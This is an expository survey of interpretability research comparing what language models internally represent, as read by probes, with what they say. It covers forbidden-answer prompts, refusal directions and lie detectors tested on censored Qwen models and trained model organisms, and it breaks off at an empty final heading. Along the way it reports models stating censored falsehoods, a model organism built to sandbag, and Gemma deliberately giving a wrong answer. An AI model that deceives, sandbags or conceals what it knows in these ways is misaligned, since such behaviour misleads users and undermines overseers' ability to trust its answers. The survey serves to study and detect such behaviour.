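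When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. P(True) scored both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, which counts as perfect knowledge, but it scored "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.08. Read as probabilities, these scores mean that every candidate is more likely wrong than right, so a perfect ranking need not involve a confident internal answer. It is also unclear whether such a ranking amounts to a belief.

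On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the correct one first. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. This large gap looks like a failure of retrieval. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Part of the 40% gap may also reflect the probe's training on about 2,000 questions, since the output scores had no such training.

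### The model that always said YES

Villuri and colleagues asked how much of the gap can be found only with a probe. In their test of logical conclusions, Qwen3-0.6B answered YES 1,200 times. The test uses 30 patterns of argument, each written out in 20 subject areas, and the invalid conclusions differ from the valid ones by a single change of meaning. To test the probe on each pattern, they trained it and chose its layer using the other 29.

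The logit margin reached an AUC of 0.887, against 0.964 for the probe, so most of the information was still present just before the answer. The errors arose because every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted only a new threshold, about 2.9, on 29 patterns at a time and applied it to the thirtieth. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the ranking of the trials stayed largely the same.

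They distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information about the truth:

| | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealment | About 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | About the same as the margin | Nothing in this audit |

"Concealment" means that the model computes the verdict but the weights that score the answer words don't use it, and the term doesn't imply intent. "Absence" means only that a linear probe can't find the verdict. Qwen3-0.6B mostly shows miscalibration, with a little concealment that accounts for the probe's advantage of 0.076.

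In larger models of the same family, this advantage almost disappears:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model gave worse free answers than the 4B model because 113 of its answers contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrinks partly because of a ceiling effect, since a margin with an AUC of 0.980 leaves the probe at most 0.020 to gain. The probe closed about two thirds of the gap between the margin's AUC and 1 at 0.6B, and a little under half at 8B, so its advantage declined much less relative to the room available. The ceiling may also help explain why Gekhman and colleagues found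 such large gaps in models of similar size, because their questions about obscure facts were far harder and left the probe more room to improve on the margin.

The 4B model made 82 mistakes, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of them. This is the kind of gap people mean when they say a model contradicts itself. The probe was right on 95.0% of all trials, which implies that it was also wrong on about 30 that the model answered correctly. So when the two disagreed, the model was right more than a third of the time, and a disagreement on one question is fairly weak evidence that the model had the right answer inside it.

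The 0.6B model already had a biased threshold before its instruction training, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the bias didn't come from training to please users. The bias also depends heavily on wording. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the ranking of trials changed much less.

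A stranger failure appeared when the models had to answer with a letter, B for a supported conclusion and A for an unsupported one. In one ordering of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked supported and unsupported conclusions almost perfectly backwards. A new threshold can't fix a reversed ranking. The model could evidently tell valid conclusions from invalid ones but systematically gave the wrong letter. From the outside, this would look more like lying than anything else in the study, but the model probably mixed up the letters.

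### Controls for what the probe reads

A probe can also reach a high AUC by picking up on something easier than the task. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. The premises made a larger difference when the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence with the roles swapped, such as A supervising B in place of B supervising A, where the probe reached 0.592 without them and 0.915 with them.

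Their ant-on-a-grid task removes this shortcut. Every false position is the true end point of a different path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether the answer is true, and a probe that saw only the position scored exactly 0.500. On long paths, both the probe and the margin detected little. On paths of two or three moves, the model still always answered YES, but the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The probe's advantage of 0.118 was larger than on the logic task, so concealment isn't just a by-product of plausible wording.

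The results were much less favourable to probes when the models wrote conclusions in their own words. With correctness judged by keywords, a simple classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, reached an AUC of 0.870 on new material, compared with 0.856 for the probe. When other language models judged correctness more carefully, the text features beat the 4B model's hidden states by 12 to 13 points. The models being tested often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot from the text alone.

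Villuri and colleagues take this as a warning about the earlier probing studies, most of which let models write freely. The warning probably applies less to short factual questions than to half-finished logical conclusions, because "Hartford" and "Boston" look equally complete as answers and surface features would be less useful for telling them apart. Gekhman and colleagues also compared candidate answers to the same question and included P(True), which partly serves the control's purpose. But a probe's score means little until someone has shown that the visible text doesn't predict the same thing.

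### Readings taken while the model reasons

The readings described so far each come from a single moment. When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can take readings throughout the text to see when the answer forms. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of doing this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. A probe predicted the model's eventual answer from its hidden states so far. "Forced answering" cut the reasoning off and made the model choose at once. A second language model read the reasoning up to that point and judged whether it had indicated an answer.

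Boppana and colleagues found that an ordinary linear probe on one token did no better than chance, so they used an attention probe, which combines tokens using learned weights. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, this probe and forced answering could predict the final answer well almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe, forced answering and the text reader all started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers also compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the text reader rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the harder questions, some of its written reasoning revealed the answer later than the probe did.

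In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and remained so. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe favoured B as soon as the prompt ended, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. When the experimenters cut the reasoning off once the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original performance on the easier test and saved 68% of the tokens.

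Unlike the gap in the heater example, this mismatch is between the probe's prediction and the indecision the model displays before answering. The probe predicts what the model will say, whether or not it is true, and in these cases the model did say it. For the bronchus question in the previous section, such a probe could help show whether the model really wavered between A and C.

The answer does sometimes change along the way. On a question about Python, the probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right for version 2 of the language. Around step 38 the model identified the question as being about version 3, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe's reading. Steps in which the model backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident responses and 4.5% in the others. Within a response, however,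 these remarks did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe, and whether the remark or the shift came first depended on the model and the test. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model had not settled on an answer, but weak evidence that two answers were competing at that moment.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues studied 200 runs in which gpt-oss-20b moved through a small grid with walls to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained probes to read what the model believed about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They used its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move, given what the probes read, minus the expected value of the move the model made. If the best move is up, worth 1.0 on average,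 and the model goes left, worth 0.6, the gap is 0.4.

The average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to move at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. Surprisingly, the probes were less accurate after reasoning, identifying the exact location in 13.1% of cases, compared with 34.8% before. A sharper reading of the grid therefore does not explain why the moves became more consistent.

These numbers depend on a weak estimate of value. It predicted 29.2% of the model's new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If the estimate is wrong about the model's goal, a sensible move can look like a contradiction. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the estimate separately before and after reasoning, which makes the two averages harder to compare.

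Three cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model moved into a wall, but when asked in a separate run whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. The separate question may have drawn its attention to the wall, as with the incompatible personas discussed at the beginning, and three cases can't show how often this happens.

They also forced the model to choose a move at many points during its reasoning. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through and nearly always before the model stated a decision. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, so early on the probability was spread over several moves. This spread is closer to competition than a gap is, but a model that hasn't yet worked out the route would also produce it.

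### Answering questions that have no answer

A probe can identify unanswerable questions far more reliably than the model declines to answer them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was tested on 3,369 questions, about a third of which have no knowable answer. A linear probe on its hidden states separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two groups, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

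The model also declines 27% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the unanswerable ones, so whether it declines seems to have little to do with what the probe detects. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones it answers even look slightly more unanswerable in its hidden states than the ones it declines. The probe may be picking up a difference in style. The answerable questions come from trivia and similar tests, while many of the unanswerable ones are hypothetical, subjective or about the future, and the probe was trained and tested on questions from the same collection. Telling these two kinds of question apart does not require any judgment about whether to answer, so the probe's success does not show that the model recognises an impossible question and bluffs.

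No instruction told Llama to answer the unanswerable questions, and no rule kept Qwen from writing NO or Gemma from naming Volvo. The gaps in this section all arose without a prohibition. If a probe read Yes while the heater chatbot wrote No, that would support the first step of the claim, that the model had worked out the true answer, but it would not establish the second, that the model had registered a rule against giving it.

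## Experiments that forbid the correct answer in the prompt

To test whether a prohibition can make a model give a wrong answer when it knows the right one, researchers can put the prohibition in the prompt. They pick a question the model can answer, forbid the correct answer, and compare the result with a prompt that forbids an irrelevant word. If the model answers correctly only when the irrelevant word is forbidden, neither ignorance nor a general bias toward certain words can easily explain the difference.

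### Forbidding California

In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on Llama 2, a family of chat models now several generations old. They told the model to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a particular word, then gave it the beginning of a fact, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". In a "competing" prompt, the forbidden word was the correct answer, California, so the model could hardly be both truthful and obedient. In a "non-competing" prompt, it was a wrong answer, such as Florida. They used only facts that Llama 2 could complete correctly.

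On average, forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than 1,000-fold compared with forbidding a wrong one. If the model would otherwise say California with a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1), a 1,000-fold drop in the odds reduces that probability to about 0.09. The two prompts differ only in the forbidden word, so this is strong evidence that the prohibition causes the change of answer.

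Wang and colleagues then looked for the components that suppress the correct answer. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the last hidden state is the sum of 1,057 components: the token's initial representation, the outputs of 32 feed-forward networks (one per layer, each processing a token on its own), and the outputs of 1,024 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. The researchers replaced a component's output in a non-competing run with its output from the matching competing prompt, and measured how far the odds of the correct answer fell. The 35 most important components together reproduced the full suppression. It took 36 in the 13-billion-parameter version and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter version, although both have more components in total.

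The ten most important attention heads directed 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. The suppressing heads also attended to it more when it was the correct answer than when it was irrelevant, so some of them must be using information beyond the rule itself, presumably about what the answer is. This makes them candidates for a prohibition signal.

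The suppressing heads can easily be triggered by mistake, though. When the prompt forbade the irrelevant word "floor", the model completed the bridge sentence with California 96.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then changed the opening of the prompt to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The figure fell to 17.7%, and San Francisco became the most likely answer. The heads had responded to California although no rule forbade it, so activity in them doesn't prove that a model has correctly identified a rule. The researchers describe the mechanism as closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

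### White bears

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords, and 136 writing tasks such as "Describe an arctic environment". Each task had several versions that told the model to include the concept, told it not to mention the concept, or left the concept out. They discarded texts in which the model broke the rule, and trained linear probes to detect the concept in the model's hidden states.

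The probes could still detect the forbidden concepts. With hidden states averaged over all tokens, their overall AUC was 0.92. At the layer with the largest effect, the average probe score was 0.79 for forbidden concepts and 0.16 for absent ones. Across the experiments, scores were highest for concepts the model had to include, somewhat lower for forbidden ones, and much lower for absent ones. The stronger form of the white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept makes it more active than asking for it, did not appear consistently.

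The probes' success here is unsurprising, because the instruction "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear". The 0.79 score is an average over all tokens, including those words, and comes from the first layer, where the model has done little with them. Readings at the last token are more informative. The score for forbidden concepts there peaked at 0.67 in the third layer, against 0.39 for absent ones. The difference shrank in deeper layers, while concepts the model had to include remained readable.

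Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried prompts that didn't name the concept ("Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). The probes still detected the concept in Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. This rules out simple word matching, but the prompt still describes the animal, and a model that understands the description will represent the animal. Texts written under a prohibition were only slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept, by 0.012 on a similarity score. The researchers call their evidence correlational and leave open whether the lingering representation helps the model obey.

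Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports the same ordering in Claude with a different method. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that makes Claude more likely to say that word later. When they told Claude not to think about something, the corresponding pattern was weaker than when they told it to think about it, but much stronger than when they didn't mention it. The patterns for "damn" and "failure" often became active too, which Anthropic interprets as Claude seeming to recognise its own lapse. This may be a sign of monitoring, but the two words also fit any description of someone failing at this exercise. The task also differs from the heater case, where a model told not to *say* "California" can still represent California without breaking the rule. A model told not to *think* of a bear breaks the rule by representing one.

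In a third study, *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely each model was to say X. They report that the instruction often made X more likely, especially when the intervening text was on a related topic. However, their comparison prompts either left out both the instruction and the word, or repeated the instruction with much more text after it, so neither comparison separates the effect of forbidding a word from the effect of having just mentioned it. Some of the nine models had also never been trained to follow instructions, and gpt-oss-20b, one of the two largest, showed little or no increase.

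### Pushes toward and away from the word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) traced a forbidden word through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France or "beans" for "Spill the ___". Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model gives this word when nothing forbids it. Rana then added "Do not use the word" followed by the word, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

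The model broke the rule in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. A fitted curve gives the probability of a violation as

p = 1/(1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀))

which is about 17% for a word with a P₀ of 0.5 and 45% for a word the model was certain to say. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

Among the prompts with a P₀ of at least 0.8, the instruction lowered the forbidden word's probability by an average of 0.90 where the model's most likely answer obeyed the rule, but by only 0.19 where it broke the rule. Some of this difference follows from how breaking the rule is defined, since the word has to keep a fairly high probability to be the top answer. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model broke the rule and 13% of those where it obeyed. Naming a word can therefore make it more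 likely, but when the model breaks the rule, it is usually because the instruction doesn't lower the word's probability enough.

The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the "Do not" before it in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this pattern can't explain why some prompts fail. The first version of Rana's paper did not make this comparison, and the omission shows why any proposed internal sign of conflict should be checked in successes as well as failures.

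The evidence for opposing pressures comes from the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana converted the hidden state at each layer into answer probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The forbidden word had almost no probability up to layer 21 (counting from 0). Its probability then rose quickly, with or without the rule. When the model went on to obey, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, but when the model disobeyed, it kept rising. In the final layer, for words with a high P₀, the feed-forward network added 9.7 to the forbidden word's score when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed, while attention subtracted 1.2 and 0.8, respectively.

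These figures cover only the forbidden word's score, so they are not enough to show that parts of the model are working against each other. Probabilities depend on differences between scores, so if the feed-forward network also added 9.7 to the score of every other plausible answer, it would not favour the forbidden word. Comparing these figures with the contributions to the score of the word the model gave instead would show whether the network favoured the forbidden word.

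Rana also tested causation by replacing the hidden state just before the answer with the one from a run without the rule. In successes, doing this after layer 25 raised the forbidden word's probability by no more than 0.07. Doing it after layer 26 raised it by 0.24, and after the final layer by 0.38. The last figure is the instruction's entire effect, since the model computes nothing further before scoring the words. The small increase after layer 25 implies that the last two layers can suppress the word even when they receive a hidden state computed without the rule, probably because they still have access to the rule from earlier in the text. In this model, much of the suppression seems to happen late, after the forbidden answer has begun to form.

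### Competition or a filter

To avoid a particular word, a model needs some information about which word to avoid, just as a chat program that blocks swearing has to store a list of swear words. We would therefore expect traces of "white bear" to persist in any model that follows the rule, and they don't show that the model is drawn toward saying it.

Suppose California has a score of 12 and Nevada a score of 6. If a rule subtracts 8 from California's score, it falls to 4 and the model outputs Nevada. A simple filter could do this by subtracting 8 from the score of any forbidden word, whether or not that word was the answer. The filter has to represent the word, but it doesn't need information about where the bridge is. A model could also identify California as the answer, detect that the rule excludes it, and then search for an alternative. Both processes would produce the same false answer,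 and a probe could find "California" in both.

The evidence suggests that the models do more than apply a fixed filter to the forbidden word. Llama 2's suppressing heads attended more to that word when it was the correct answer, and in Qwen the word's signal rose before it fell. However, the two answers compete only if both are active at once. Wang and colleagues measured suppression of the correct answer, and Rana traced the forbidden word, but neither tracked the replacement through the layers. Nevada may therefore become active only after California has faded. The conflict score that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used for Paris and New York could be applied here, since it requires measuring both answers.

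### Avoiding a word without saying anything false

Forbidding a word is usually not an instruction to lie. In the party game Taboo, players describe a target word without using a list of related words, and good players do this truthfully. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the game with 194 Italian cards. When Gemma 3 4B was not told the forbidden words, 34.0% of its descriptions followed the rules, compared with 91.2% when the prompt listed them. With the list, gpt-oss-20b followed the rules in 72.2% of its descriptions without reasoning text and 97.4% with it.

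Candussio and colleagues also enforced the rule with an external program that blocked the model from choosing forbidden words. Gemma then followed the rules in 96.4% or 98.5% of cases, depending on how the program worked. From the descriptions alone, a reader would have trouble telling whether the model had obeyed a rule or the program had intervened, as with DeepSeek's online service.

In another condition, the researchers left the list of forbidden words out of the prompt and instead steered Gemma's hidden states away from features linked to those words. Only 55.7% of descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than when the prompt named the words. One would expect this if a model needs to represent a word to avoid it. It could also mean that the researchers picked poor features, since a feature can be active for a word without having much influence on whether the model says it.

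The models avoided the forbidden words by paraphrasing, and a chatbot asked about the heater could do the same. "I can't discuss recalls" would obey the shop's instruction without being false. The one-word format of *Forbidden Facts* leaves almost no room for such an answer, so its false answers are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could obey without saying anything false. Rana's experiment counted any answer without the forbidden word as a success, whether it was a synonym or a false answer, and completing "A penny for your ___" with the wrong word isn't a lie. A model's ability to suppress a word is therefore weak evidence of how readily it will state a falsehood.

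### Detecting a reason not to answer

When the rule is in the prompt, a probe may be detecting only its wording. A useful prohibition signal should be stronger when the rule excludes the true answer than when the same rule is present but makes no difference. For the shop's chatbot, one could compare the signal for a recalled heater with the signal for one that hasn't been recalled. Most research on detection has studied somewhat different questions, such as which instruction a model will obey or whether a request is harmful.

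Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of conflicting instructions. In one example, the system prompt (where a developer's instructions go) required at least ten sentences and the user's message required fewer than five. Other pairs attributed the conflicting instructions to a chief executive and an intern, or to a majority and a minority of experts. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the response predicted whether the model would obey the higher-ranking instruction, the other one or neither. Their AUC was above 0.89, and it rose mostly over the first ten or so of the model's 32 layers.

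This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes into one AUC and some outcomes were much more common than others. If they made up 80%, 15% and 5% of responses, a probe that ignored the hidden states and always gave those probabilities would score about 0.88. The actual shares may have been more even, so the probes may well have found a real signal, but the AUC alone doesn't show how strong it is. The probes also predict which instruction the model follows, and the model could choose one without registering that the two conflict.

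Zeng also measured how the words of each instruction affected the score of the first word of the response. In 25.6% of the conflicts between system and user instructions, the two pushed this score in opposite directions, which is more direct evidence of opposition than the probes provide. But an attempt to steer the model toward the system prompt did not show that the researchers could control which instruction it obeyed. The intervention shortened the response both when the system prompt asked for brevity and when the user did, and random interventions sometimes had a similar effect.

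A model can also have reason not to answer because the question is impossible. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 models on questions such as the cotangent of −540 degrees, which is undefined. They paired each impossible question with a similar one that had an answer. A single direction in the hidden states separated the two groups with an average AUC of 0.94. Because the paired questions were similar, a difference in style is a less likely explanation for this result than it was for the unanswerable questions in the previous section. The models still often answered the impossible questions.

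Du and Hu compared this direction with the refusal direction, which is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier researchers had found that removing the refusal direction stops models from refusing. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.087, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, so recognising an impossible question seems to have little to do with the mechanism for refusing harmful requests.

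The result depends on first removing the main ways in which the answerable questions differ from one another. Without this step, the average cosine is 0.24 and the highest is 0.78, values that Du and Hu attribute mostly to shared topic and format. It is also unclear whether the two directions should match, because models that noticed a problem almost never refused outright, but said that the expression was undefined or invalid. The direction that separated these responses from ordinary wrong answers had a cosine of 0.40 with the recognition direction. Recognition does affect behaviour to some extent. Steering Mistral 7B along the recognition direction changed how often it treated questions as invalid by 33 to 44 percentage points more than random steering did, though the results for three other models were less consistent.

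In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the directions for refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals due to safety had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models, at the layer where they were most alike. They kept only questions that all six models refused, so both directions include the decision to refuse. Du and Hu's direction reflects whether a question is impossible, regardless of how the model responds. Despite the apparent contradiction, the two results are compatible if models detect different problems in different ways but use much of the same machinery to decline.

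Experiments with harmful requests separate noticing from declining more clearly. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined requests that models had handled wrongly, by refusing harmless ones or accepting harmful ones. At the last token of the request, the models' hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that precedes the response, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. For example, a harmless request that the model refused grouped with harmless requests at the first position and with refused requests at the second.

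To test the difference causally, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and required the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the reply could stay at "No" even if steering had changed the model's judgment of harm. In the discussion under the online post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers say that the refusal direction may work by eliciting typical refusal words, and "No" is one of them.

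*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) avoids this problem by removing the refusal direction. In OLMo-3 7B, this reduced refusals from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's score on moral judgments (from 0.75 to 0.73). *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar separation between detecting a politically sensitive topic and acting on it in nine models from five developers, although there the prohibition comes from training.

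An internal signal for harmfulness can exist and still add little information beyond the model's behaviour. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared internal readings of harmfulness in 15 models with the models' own refusals as ways to detect harm. At the same false-alarm rate, the internal readings did no better. That comparison works because a refusal is visible. When a shop's rule forbids a chatbot from admitting that a heater has been recalled, and the chatbot tells a customer that it has not, the answer shows no sign of the rule. An internal reading would have more to add there, but it would have to detect the rule itself, and neither harmfulness nor refusal is a good proxy for that.

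## Lie detectors tested on censored and specially trained models

In this research, a lie detector classifies whether a model's statement contradicts what the model holds true. Some detectors are probes, some rely on follow-up questions, and some are other models that read the transcript. To test a detector, researchers need statements they can confidently label as lies or as honest, so they must already know what the model holds true. An answer key isn't enough, because a model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. Asking the model isn't reliable either, because a model keeping up a lie would presumably also lie about what it holds true.

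*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a circularity in testing lie detectors. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only test a detector on lies that another method has caught.

### How researchers establish what a model holds true

The simplest approach is to ask a question several times in neutral conditions and treat a different answer under pressure as a lie. This fails if the pressure changes what the model takes to be true, as seems to have happened when Gemini was told in its instructions that it was Qwen. The approach also depends on questions with reliable answer keys. *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lie-detection tests by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), includes multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics, asked with and without a warning that a correct answer would help the user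 cause harm. If a model answers correctly without the warning and incorrectly with it, the incorrect answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the underlying questions, and it found faults in the answer key for nearly a third of them. In transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model rejected the official answer in 34% of the supposed lies, compared with 13% of the supposedly honest responses.

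Even when a model really does switch from a right answer to a wrong one, it may not be trying to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question from an earlier version of this test, in which the user claims to be building a biological weapon and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal". The model apparently had reason both to refuse and to follow the required format, and the wrong letter was a compromise. This is a fairly good candidate for internal conflict, but a poor example of a lie, because the model immediately revealed that it had answered wrongly on purpose.

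Reasoning text can provide a clearer label. If a model writes that the true answer is yes and that it will say no, few people would dispute that its answer is knowingly false. But Smith and colleagues point out that lies the model doesn't spell out would be labeled honest, and that a detector scored on the spelled-out lies may only be responding to explicit talk of deception. The method is no help when the reasoning is empty, as it often was when models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answered questions on sensitive topics.

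Researchers can also train a model organism, a model deliberately given a behaviour so that they can study it. They might train it to hold a secret belief and deny it. But this training shapes what the model writes, and may produce the denial without the belief. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner thinks.

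Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. In several cases the developers had checked only the models' behaviour. One family underperforms on tests, but its developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly). Many organisms also start from Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. When questioned about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, Llama without any special training answered that it had them 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

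### Near-perfect and near-chance results

These labeling problems make it hard to compare two influential studies from 2025. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on prompts that called for honesty or deception. In one test scenario, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an inside tip and then has to report to its boss. The main result was that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses, with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones.

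Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the published code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses, although the method called for one average score per response. With the threshold corrected, the share of deceptive responses caught on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The study's AUCs don't depend on a threshold, and Haralambiev (2026) gives them as 0.96 to 0.999 in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*. The probes could evidently rank these responses very well, but choosing a threshold was much harder.

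*Liars' Bench* then tested a probe of this type and another kind of detector on lies that models had been instructed or trained to tell. Their balanced accuracy was near chance in many settings. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest statements it doesn't flag, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0.5.

The two studies used different lies, and both may have labeled responses as lies when they weren't. The trading prompt gives the model an elaborate persona, and Smith and colleagues ask whether the model is deceiving anyone or only playing the part. If it is only playing the part, the near-perfect scores might come from detecting role-play. Some of the near-chance scores might come from specially trained models that weren't lying.

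### Models trained to censor

Researchers can avoid relying on artificial model organisms by studying models whose developers trained them to give false answers for other reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Chinese models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Their test has 90 questions on 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. They chose the questions from 960 candidates, mostly because Qwen3-32B answered them inaccurately. For comparison, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers, since that model doesn't censor these topics, and had a different model verify the facts.

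The main evidence that the Qwen models contain the facts they deny is that, when asked the same question repeatedly, they usually give falsehoods but occasionally give the facts. Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller model yielded 26% of the facts, and the figure rose to 73% after an intervention that supplied no information about the topics. The additional facts must have come from the model, which rules out simple ignorance for much of the material. This doesn't show that those facts were active in the model while it was writing a false answer. Casademunt and colleagues also favored questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers over questions the models always refused, so the 90 questions can't show how common this kind of knowledge is.

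To test lie detectors, they labeled an answer truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half of the facts and contradicted none. They labeled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half of the facts, even if it contradicted none. An evasive answer could therefore count as untruthful without containing a false statement. They discarded answers that met neither definition.

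For their simplest detector, Casademunt and colleagues showed the censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. Its balanced accuracy was close to GPT-4.1-mini's on the same answers, a score they treated as an upper bound. Asking the model to confess to inaccuracies in its last response worked less well. Qwen3-32B caught many falsehoods this way but raised more false alarms, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

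The censored models can still recognise their own falsehoods fairly well, as long as they aren't asked to admit to one. But they make this judgment in response to a separate question, and may not have made it while answering. Probes are more informative here because they read the hidden states of the answer itself. Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on 306 pairs of exchanges unrelated to China. In one pair, the user asks for accurate information in the first exchange and inaccurate information in the second, and the reply in both is that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. On the censored answers, the probe did nearly as well as self-classification for the smaller model, but worse for Qwen3-32B.

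They interpret this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but the training pairs suggest another explanation. The reply about the blue whale is true both times, so the probe can't have learned from that pair to separate true sentences from false ones. It had to learn a difference caused by the instruction, perhaps a state associated with being expected to say false things, and censorship training may produce something similar. The data were also partly related to censorship, because the researchers chose between versions of the probe partly by how well they did on answers to ten additional censored questions.

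### Models trained to deny what they know

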